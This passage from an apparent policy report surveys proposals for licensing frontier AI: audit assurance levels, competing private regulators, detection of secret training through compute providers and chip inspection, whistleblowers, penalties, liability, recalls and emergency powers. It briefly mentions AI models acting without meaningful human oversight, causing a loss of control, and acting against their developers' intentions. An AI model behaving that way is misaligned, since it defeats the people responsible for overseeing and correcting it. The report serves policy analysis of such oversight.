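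Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties to AI companies and to wait before moving between auditing and jobs at those companies. They would also use standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They called for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

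An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat it as expired once those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture would get a thorough periodic review, major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes. A permit could likewise lapse if the company removed a safeguard that the auditor had relied on.

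The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Assurance level | What the paper says about it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the best current practice, and suits frontier AI generally as a starting point |
| 2 | Gives auditors more secret information and a view of the whole company; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| 4 | Would rule out significant deception by the company, but is not yet feasible either |

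Under the 2025 bill, a permit could be based on a level 1 or level 2 audit, but neither can rule out that a company is deliberately deceiving its auditors, as Volkswagen deceived regulators about its emissions. The agency would have to accept that risk or investigate for itself.

### Private regulators that compete

An auditor usually checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system in which private regulators would also write the detailed rules. Gillian Hadfield had earlier helped design the national registry, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

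Hadfield and Clark wanted to solve two problems. Officials understand the technology too poorly to write technical requirements, but if industry writes them, private companies decide how much risk the public must bear. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have the government choose the outcome and let private regulators find ways to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later.

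Their main example concerns biological weapons. The government first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. It then appoints a group of experts to decide which testers deserve a licence. At first the group applies a broad principle, such as whether a tester's work justifies high confidence that attackers could not use a model to make a biological weapon more easily. The testers develop their own methods for attacking the models, and the experts regularly judge how well those methods work. As the experts learn more, they replace parts of the principle with specific measures.

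The argument for competition is that the tests still have to be invented, and competition would encourage people to invent them. Hadfield and Clark think investors would pay for this research if successful regulators could earn a profit, and that engineers might leave AI companies to start regulatory firms. They doubt that government employees would have the same incentives to innovate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act's plan to license independent verifiers, adds that each verifier would build a track record.

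Hadfield points to the partly similar system for regulating American stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and oversees its work. But brokers cannot choose a different regulator, so the authority's record is little evidence of what competition between regulators would do.

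In contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make private certification voluntary. A certified developer would receive protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. A developer could refuse certification and accept the legal risk, so this is not licensing. The legal protection would also make a bad certifier more harmful, because people harmed by a poorly tested model might be unable to sue its developer.

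### Would the most lenient regulator win?

The obvious danger is a race to the bottom, in which private regulators attract clients by asking less of them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, makes this objection. Hadfield and Clark raise it themselves and give two examples of private checks that failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems for the 737 MAX and had too little money to supervise the company.

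They reply that private regulators should compete on cost and convenience but never on safety, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the required outcome. A lenient regulator might gain a few clients, but it would lose them all when it lost its licence. Rivals would also have a reason to report it. Officials could concentrate on five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand AI companies. Hadfield concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public officials, and may be less likely, since they can afford more expertise.

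This reply is convincing for a product such as self-driving cars, where the government can count accidents and compare regulators, but much less convincing for rare catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 2% chance. The lenient regulator is four times as dangerous, but it still has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with about 98% for the careful one. Officials who waited for results would therefore learn almost nothing about which regulator was safer before a disaster happened.

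To check a private regulator's work, governments would have to attack a sample of the models it approved and see what it had missed. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need their own technical experts and reliable funding to do this. The plan may reduce the number of experts governments need, but it does not solve the hiring problem that helped inspire it.

The frontier market may also be too small for regulators to compete. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected only five to ten frontier developers in the US, so there would be about as many companies as regulators, and officials would gain little by supervising the regulators instead of the companies. If six developers of similar size shared three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. A government might hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence, because that would leave two of the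 country's leading AI companies without a regulator. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a certain type of AI. They suggest making it easier for companies to switch regulators, but this also makes it easier to leave a strict one.

AI companies could pay into a common fund, with the government assigning a regulator to each company. Guha and colleagues suggest pooled payment for auditors. This arrangement would remove much of the regulators' incentive to please clients, but also their reward for attracting clients with cheaper and better methods. The government could restore some of that reward by giving more work to regulators that found dangers others had missed.

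### Is licensing feasible at all?

Some critics think the choice of reviewer matters little because licensing would fail anyway. In a June 2023 post, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that costs were falling and knowledge was spreading too fast for governments to confine capable models to a few licensed companies. Trying to do so could also leave thousands of products dependent on the same few models, so that a single flaw might affect them all. They preferred to strengthen defences where attackers do harm.

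Guha and colleagues made a broader case, comparing four forms of regulation. They looked at whether the technical methods exist, whether the government could run the system, and what harm it might do:

| Form of regulation | Technical problem | Problem for the government | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some information may be impossible to collect | Checking claims takes expertise | An uneven burden on companies |
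| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many filings, and evasion | Less independent research |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to write for a model with no fixed use | Officials must approve, monitor and revoke licences | Protection for established companies |
| Auditing | Few agreed criteria | Auditors may not be independent | High costs, especially for small companies |

Licensing does worst in this comparison because it can't begin until most of the other problems are solved. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a research summary for policymakers, warned that setting up an agency and its standards would take months or years. It also warned that licensing could, at worst, make the public less safe by obstructing useful safety research.

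Guha and colleagues also questioned whether models were the right thing to license. In 2010, when scientists announced the first living cell controlled by an artificial genome, people feared that amateurs would soon be making biological weapons, but they did not. In 2023 a study at MIT reported that chatbots had given students with no scientific training advice on starting a pandemic, and Guha and colleagues found much the same advice on Wikipedia. They thought inspecting laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order might do more good than licensing models.

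Advocates can answer the point about Wikipedia well, because their licensing conditions count only the danger a model adds. A comparison with 2023 chatbots also cannot settle how much danger Mythos adds. Better control of laboratories would be worthwhile anyway, but it would do nothing about attacks on computer networks.

They can also say that licensing helps even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. A one-year delay would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted them to do. This reply works for flaws that can be fixed in time, but it is weaker for biological threats, because a year may not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

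The objection about standards remains largely unanswered. Advocates can begin with broad principles and safety cases, but two of the audit levels Brundage and colleagues describe are infeasible, so nobody can yet verify everything a strict licence would need to establish. Guha and colleagues recommended mandatory and voluntary reporting of harmful incidents, and outside audits under government supervision. Both would also produce evidence and trained auditors that a later licensing system could use.

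### Established companies and regulatory capture

Licensing often protects companies that already have a licence. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.1 billion. They also cite a study in which new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations (2026)* notes that the high fixed costs of certification and continuous auditing make it harder for new companies to enter a market.

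Fixed review costs are a heavier burden for smaller companies. If a review cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 14% to the cost of a $70 million model. A delay would also hurt a smaller company more if it had only one product to sell.

Advocates reply that a high threshold exempts small companies, and that any company able to pay for frontier training can afford a review. That answer held when only the largest training runs produced dangerous models. More efficient training lets smaller companies produce them too, so regulators must choose between exempting those companies and covering every dangerous model. Subsidies and standard forms would ease the burden of review, but advocates have not shown how to avoid this conflict entirely.

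Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 to license AI platforms with enough users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a licence that depends on a company's size could miss the next company to make a similar breakthrough.

Regulatory capture can begin before a regulator exists. Research on American health care has linked lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will require licences in related occupations. OpenAI published its federal plan on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the plan would write recent state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A company that offers lawmakers a complete plan while they are still looking for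 one has a considerable advantage.

However, industry support does not prove that a rule is bad. Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Advocates would protect the regulator from industry influence by giving it its own experts and limiting moves between government and industry. These measures reduce the risk, but no proposal removes it. A licence makes favouritism more harmful because an official who favours one company can keep its competitors off the market.

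### Open models and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responded to *Frontier AI Regulation* in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies and governments with full access to the best models, and leave everyone else with whatever version those companies chose to offer. He thought it safer to let society defend itself with widely available tools, and preferred to regulate how people use models instead of how developers build them.

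Guha and colleagues cite Howard's essay on a related benefit of openness. Outsiders who can inspect software often find its security flaws, and licensing might make it harder for users to expose problems in AI models. Bias, for example, is easier to measure in an open model.

Publishing weights cannot be undone, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted to delay publication until it appeared safe enough. Most open models would remain legal under a high threshold. Outside researchers could still study restricted models if companies had to give them access. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith.

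This does more to protect research than to answer Howard. A researcher who needs access from a company is less independent than one who can download the model, even if the law guarantees it. A deployment licence would also let the company use a more powerful model for its own advantage while the public waits.

Advocates can point out that frontier AI is already concentrated because few companies can afford it. They could also add rules on internal use, as Salvador's scheme does, and make fair access a condition of a licence. But those rules would give officials more power, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how suddenly a government can decide who may use a model. None of the licensing designs fully resolves Howard's worry about the people who control the best models and the people who license them.

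### Models from other countries

Foreign open-weight models present the hardest practical problem. The best of them are now months behind the leading American models, so a criminal who cannot use a restricted American model may soon be able to download a comparable one. Guha and colleagues thought it would be especially difficult to prevent unlicensed development abroad. They compared it to export controls, which had to focus on computer chips because governments could not track software. Companies then avoided those controls by altering their products.

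Hadfield proposes controlling access to the market, as her registry would. Regulatory markets could make it cheaper for foreign companies to comply, since one private regulator could hold licences in several countries while each country set its own requirements. The US and China would not have to agree on technical standards. Controlling market access could work well for a foreign company that sells to American banks, but poorly for one that gives its model away. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that, under regulatory markets, governments would still struggle to control bad actors once powerful open models had spread.

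Licensing would still give defenders some time to prepare. Officials who tested the leading American models would learn what foreign models might be able to do a few months later, and could warn the people who would have to defend against them. But the review could use up some of that time. If foreign models were six months behind and each American release waited two months for approval, the lead of publicly released American models would shrink to four months. Giving defenders early access during the review would let them use the delay to prepare.

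An agreement between the main AI countries could close more of the gap, but it would have to cover publishing weights as well as selling AI services. Without such an agreement, even if a national licence kept a dangerous American model off the market and protected its weights from theft, people could still download a foreign model with the same ability a few months later.

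## How would a regulator find violations?

A regulator can refuse a licence only to a company that applies for one. A company might train a large model in secret, leave a bad test result out of its filing, release a different version from the one officials approved, or let its staff use a model without permission.

*Certified Safe* grades how hard these violations would be to prevent. Salvador considered secret training a "shallow" problem, because it takes a large data centre, which officials can find. False test results were "blurry", meaning that nobody can yet tell how serious the problem is. Unapproved release and unapproved internal use were "deep". Each violation calls for different powers:

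| Violation | Powers most likely to reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered training run | Records from cloud providers, inspections of data centres | Small runs look like ordinary computing |
| False filing | Demands for documents, audits, repeated tests | Officials must know what to ask for |
| Release outside the licence terms | Tests of the public product, incident reports | Small changes are hard to tell from random variation |
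| Undeclared internal use | Whistleblowers, inspection of company records | Nobody outside the company sees it |

A regulator can investigate release outside the licence terms more easily than internal use, because officials can use a released product like any other customer. Commercial buyers who check a registry would notice an unregistered model, but probably not an altered one. Even officials might miss a subtle change, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

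### Documents, inspections and incident reports

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials could then repeat the developer's tests and compare the results with its filing. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that officials can send a demand only to a company they know about. To tell whether the law covers a company, they may need to know how much compute it used for training, and they cannot demand that figure until they know the law covers the company.

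Registration rules such as New York's partly solve this problem. New York requires large developers to file before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and again every two years. This gives officials a list of companies, but not of the models those companies use internally.

Inspections and audits can uncover what a company leaves out of its filings. For example, a filing might omit a hacking test on which the model did alarmingly well. An inspector could discover the omission by interviewing the testing team or reading its records, but an official with only the filing could not. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that a draft federal bill from June 2026 relies on private audits supervised by CAISI, which would receive $100 million a year. These audits would take place after training, so they would be a poor way to find an undeclared training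 run.

Incident reports can reveal violations, but only those that lead to an incident. A report might show that a company had removed a required safeguard or was using an unapproved model. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### People inside the company

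A Volkswagen employee exposed the company's emissions fraud in August 2015 by defying supervisors and telling regulators about the software behind it. Salvador thought AI regulators would need similar help from insiders if, for example, a company secretly copied a model after a supervised training run and gave the copy to its engineers.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 people from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 90% were insiders, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Four received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% eventually went to someone outside. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, by which time a frontier model could be obsolete.

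The study recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30% that American financial regulators pay. It also recommends anonymous reporting, visas for foreign employees who come forward, and enough staff to investigate tips. Money appeared to motivate only 27% of the whistleblowers in its sample, but rewards were rarely available. The sample contains only famous cases in which someone spoke up, so it cannot show how many violations stay hidden.

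Whistleblower protections also have to cover the people likely to notice violations. California's protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who notices colleagues using an unapproved model might not qualify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most existing whistleblower laws cover all of an organisation's employees, though they usually protect only reports on certain topics that follow a set procedure. A licensing law could cover everyone who works on a model and name unlicensed use as a protected topic. The June draft bill includes federal whistleblower protections, but it could override state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

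A company that monitors its staff's computers might identify someone who reports online. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests having employees visit a building that the inspectors control. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the company cannot tell who reported something. This would be impractical for a firm with 100,000 employees, but it could work for the much smaller team that trains a frontier model. Inspectors would need to check that the company's list of team members was complete.

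### Finding customers who rent chips

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so regulators could get information from those companies as well as from the developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed adapting the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each type of chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computing operations without seeing its code or data.

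A provider would check the identity of any customer likely to cross a compute threshold. It would record the customer's directors, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and the purpose of the work. It would report customers who met the government's definition of high risk, such as those with unclear funding or requests for far more compute than leading models normally need.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer rents ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which the customer would reach after about 58 and 93 days. The provider would cut the customer off if it reached the threshold on day 116 without passing the checks. In practice the provider would probably know much sooner, because customers usually have to negotiate such large orders with its sales staff.

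A licensing authority could find unregistered training runs by checking compute providers' largest customers against its register. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report only high-risk customers and keep records on the others, so the authority would need access to those records too. Providers could also ask to see a customer's training licence before renting out enough chips to train a frontier model.

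A customer could evade the scheme by dividing its work among providers or using shell companies. Providers could share information to detect this, but they would need legal guidance because antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other. Providers also cannot easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as its final training run, so even an honest customer's total may overstate the compute used in that run.

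A company with its own data centres has no outside compute provider to report it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor their internal computing as providers would monitor their customers, but they would then be reporting on themselves. Experience with banks suggests officials would have to enforce even basic duties. Few American banks met their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

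### Checking how chips were used

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposed auditing the largest data centres directly. Auditors would receive regular anonymised reports on chip use. They might also send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation that a chip can answer quickly only if it is free. A late answer would show that the chip was busy, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the company had declared the work. Inspectors could later visit to look for tampering and check the reports against what they found.

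Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to establish what the chips had been doing. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) It has three parts:

- Each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a short digital fingerprint of that copy.
- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors rerun small parts of the training to check that the transcript could have produced the saved weights.
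- Governments keep a directory of who owns each advanced chip, so that a company cannot hide some of its chips from inspectors.

Inspectors would examine only a random sample of chips. For a training run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula simplifies to:

chips to inspect per year ≈ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 10^25 FLOP more than the legal limit to train a model. Over a year, this would occupy about 314 chips at 10^15 operations a second. If each of these chips saves a copy of the model every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding one from the past month. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 would then have about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence, so inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the company.

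Shavit also considered ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast. Catching a run of this size anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would rise with the world's stock of chips.

The staffing looks manageable, but the technology is unfinished. Researchers have no proven way to detect a forged transcript. Chips also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's proposal would have to exempt some chips from monitoring. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before the proposal might be impossible to upgrade or even locate.

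### What is ready to use?

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Among those useful for finding violations, the simplest are ready and the most informative still need research:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering work | Know-your-customer checks, chip registries, software that estimates where a chip is |
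| Needs research | Secure counting of operations on the chip, proof of how a company trained a model |
| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only after several parties approve it |

Even the methods that are ready have limits. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power use alone can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a model or simulating the weather.

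Some Nvidia chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, so a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. For ordinary companies, it only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, while a system for checking other governments should ensure that tampering leaves evidence. National licensing is therefore easier to enforce than a treaty. Even before better chips arrive, billing records, inspections and a list of chip owners could probably expose most very large secret training runs by domestic companies.

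Inspectors would have far more trouble finding a frontier training run if developers could spread it over many small sites instead of using large data centres. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are much smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the growth of frontier training.

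### Small runs and internal use

All these checks on chips work best for very large training runs, but distillation can give a model much of a larger one's ability with far less compute. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit's method takes about 60 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but more than 13,000 to catch one of 6 × 10^23. Fine-tuning uses so little compute that regulators could not realistically track it this way. They would have to test products on sale and rely on incident reports and tips.

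Internal use is harder to detect because no customers, outside researchers or competitors are there to notice a problem. It may also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper note that the versions companies use internally often lack the usual refusal training, and that internal models may be able to change code or start training runs.

California and New York require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither state requires the underlying test data. Both also expect companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The EU requires detailed reports only for models on the market. For models that a company keeps internal, EU officials mostly see a general description of its safety procedures.

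Better reports would help regulators oversee companies that are honest but vague. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers describe each internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and who oversees it. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could also record every change to a model, and inspectors could check these records. A law could replace the word "extensively" with a limit on the compute used to run a model internally. Officials could verify such a limit more easily, though the amount of compute would not closely match the level of danger.

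Shavit's chips could help here too, because they could record the weights of models that staff were using as well as models in training. An inspector might then find a model that the company had never declared. The chips' records would not show whether engineers were testing that model or relying on its work, so the inspector would also need the company's logs. If the company had falsified the logs, officials might learn the truth only from an employee.

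## What penalties and emergency powers have been proposed?

The proposed penalties range from public criticism to prison because violations vary in seriousness, from filing a form late to training a model in secret. Some bills would also give a government emergency powers to stop a dangerous model even if its developer had broken no rule.

### From public criticism to prison

Anderljung and colleagues concentrated on the milder penalties. A supervisory authority could start by naming offenders, as American and European financial regulators do when they publish their decisions on insider trading. It could also impose fines. They also pointed to an American law that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies. Such a bar would reach people whom a fine often misses, because shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine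 and the executive who decided to skip a safety test might keep both the job and the bonus.

The most severe penalties appear in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July.

| Penalty | Who proposed it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Anderljung and colleagues | Reputation, and perhaps cautious customers |
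| Fines | Anderljung and colleagues, FRONTIER Act | Money |
| Bars on individuals | Anderljung and colleagues | Particular executives |
| Suspension or loss of registration | Hadfield and colleagues | Most of its commercial customers, because they must check the registry |
| Revocation of a licence | Anderljung and colleagues, *Certified Safe* | The right to carry on the licensed activity |
| Recall of a released model | *Certified Safe* | A product that is already earning money |
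| Halt to a training run | Bengio and colleagues, *Certified Safe* | Time, and the cost of idle chips |
| Loss of access to advanced chips | Belfield, Center for AI Policy | The means to train and run models |
| Criminal penalties | Center for AI Policy, FRONTIER Act | The freedom of the people responsible |

The order is approximate because a week's halt to training could cost less than a large fine, and a public warning could ruin a small company that sells to banks. A halt is also easy to reverse, because the company can resume from its last checkpoint if the concern proves unfounded.

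Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on following agreed rules, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the proposal is modeled, links help with civilian nuclear power to inspections. This would give governments power over foreign developers that ignore their fines, as long as the chips come from countries that support the rules. Losing access would affect companies that rent their chips soonest, since a company that owns its chips could keep using them and would face a serious penalty only when it needed more or better ones.

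The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has the longest list of crimes. Mowshowitz reports prison terms of 10 to 25 years for defying an emergency order, training a model after officials refuse a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions or lying in an application. Lesser crimes, with terms of six months to a year, include using or improving a frontier model without a permit and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. Mowshowitz noticed that, perversely, a company that never applies commits the lesser crime, while one that applies, is refused and trains anyway commits the greater one. He also thought faking a low score was as bad as lying in an application and should carry the heavier sentence.

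Under the FRONTIER Act, only people who wilfully violate an emergency order or direct others to do so could face prison, for up to ten years.

### How large must a penalty be?

Salvador observed that companies are more likely to break the rules when they run little risk of getting caught, so better detection and heavier penalties both help. A simple condition shows how the two combine. A company that cares only about money will obey if:

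probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a company could gain $1 billion by secretly using an unapproved model, with a 25% chance that officials find out. To make this unprofitable on average, the company's total loss if caught must exceed $4 billion. If it stood to lose only $3 billion, its average loss would be $750 million, leaving it $250 million ahead. If officials confiscated the $1 billion gain, a fine of just over $3 billion would be enough.

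Few proposed fines come close to the amount needed to deter such a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum for most violations is $1 million a day, so a single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost would be about $91 million, less than a tenth of the gain. Actual penalties for dishonesty towards a safety regulator can be larger. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over the 737 MAX. At the same chance of detection, even a penalty of that size would deter only violations worth up to about $625 million.

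Raising the chance of detection to 50% would halve the necessary penalty to $2 billion. This is a good argument for rewarding whistleblowers, even generously. The Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them more than $500 million in 2021.

Loss of permission has an advantage over a fixed fine because the amount lost grows with the company's revenue. Under a standard three-month suspension, a company that makes $1.5 billion a month from its models would lose $4.5 billion, enough to deter the violation in the example. A company one hundredth the size would lose $45 million, enough to deter a violation worth up to about $11 million. No single fixed fine would suit both companies, since $4 billion would bankrupt the smaller one and $45 million would hardly affect the larger. Officials also don't have to estimate the gain from a violation, which the company has every reason to hide.

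Frontier developers are especially vulnerable to this penalty because competitors quickly overtake their models. A company that loses a year of approvals might have nothing competitive to sell. Salvador suggested that Boeing may have been more willing to mislead regulators because an aircraft maker depends less on releasing new designs constantly. Officials could exploit an AI company's dependence on new models without formally punishing it, by examining its next application more closely.

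The threat of losing permission deters a company less when it has no future to protect. A developer close to bankruptcy might gamble on an illegal release. A developer that believed it was about to build immensely valuable AI might expect to gain $1 trillion. If the chance of detection were 25%, deterring it would take a $4 trillion penalty, which no company could pay. Governments would have to rely on inspectors, control of chips and the threat of prison.

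### Liability for the damage

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Both victims and the government could sue. Developers would be strictly liable, so no one would have to prove carelessness, and courts could add punitive damages. If several companies shared responsibility, a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

The bill makes an exception for honest error. But a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had published the weights or that nobody foresaw the model acting against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that these terms went too far. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would instead set a standard of care, meaning the precautions developers are legally expected to take.

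In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model law for US states that limits strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. In the text, the institute objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to business customers, who have little ability to test the models or make them safer.

Salvador doubted that liability could replace approval, for three reasons. Victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands how the models work. A company that used the industry's standard precautions would probably escape blame, so it would have little reason to invent better ones. The damages could also exceed everything the company owns.

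Strict liability largely answers the first two objections, because even a careful company would have to pay. It does not answer the third, which Schuett and colleagues also raised. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. The 2024 bill would let officials require insurance as a condition of a permit, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Insurers would then have a reason to check the company's precautions, but they too would limit how much they would cover. Liability is therefore a useful addition for accidents that a company can afford, but it is a poor substitute for preventing larger ones.

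### Recalling a model

Salvador wanted regulators to be able to recall a model because new dangers can appear after approval, and a company may profit from selling a model that officials now consider unsafe. Aviation regulators already have this kind of power. In January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, the FAA grounded similar aircraft until inspectors could check them. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would also let the government reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

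Recall can work well for a model hosted on the developer's own servers. The developer can switch the model off, or move customers to an older version so that they still have a service. It can also withdraw only the dangerous capability, for example by blocking help with hacking for everyone except vetted security firms. Officials can check compliance by trying to use the model.

Even then, a recall cannot undo what the model has already done. Criminals keep the attack code it wrote for them, and competitors may have trained their own models on its answers. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. An emergency order also covers altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, unless the order provides otherwise. It covers new models too, if their developers train them substantially on the banned model's outputs after the order takes effect. But the order binds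 only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about it and acts with them, so an independent foreign company could ignore it.

Published weights are much harder to recall. A government could make the developer close its download page and perhaps stop hosting sites from distributing the weights. But the order would probably not bind people who had already downloaded them and have no dealings with the developer, and officials are unlikely to know who those people are. If officials asked everyone to delete the weights, they would probably remove mainly harmless copies, such as those held by hospitals and banks, because criminals would ignore the request.

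The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would require officials to weigh, among other risks, the possibility that an open model could not be withdrawn. A developer could reduce this risk by hosting a model for several months before publishing the weights, because users might discover a serious problem while a recall could still work.

### Who could declare an emergency?

The two bills give emergency powers to different people and limit them in different ways:

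| | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Finding | A national security risk related to AI | An imminent catastrophic risk from a particular model |
| Powers | Suspend permits, require precautions, seize weights, limit access to hardware, stop all frontier work | Suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of named models |
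| Time limit | One year, unless Congress extends it | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time |
| Appeal | No special route in Mowshowitz's account | A hearing, then a federal court |

The 2024 bill also lets the government take any other action that the new agency's head considers necessary against an imminent major security risk, as long as the action is consistent with the rest of the law. The bill's procedure for ordinary permits is much fuller. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. The company could appeal a refusal to a board, which could decide the case anew, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many chances, since wrongly approving a model could do more harm than wrongly refusing one.

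The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill adds compensation for innocent parties. This could help a hospital that loses its software because of a developer's mistake, or a developer that the government wrongly shuts down.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require permission before release, so an emergency order would be its main way to stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of weapon, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. The largest developers must hire private verifiers, who have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that such a risk is imminent.

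Every case would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on only a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent for it. The order could be narrow, for example allowing the company to keep offering the model as long as a particular safeguard is working.

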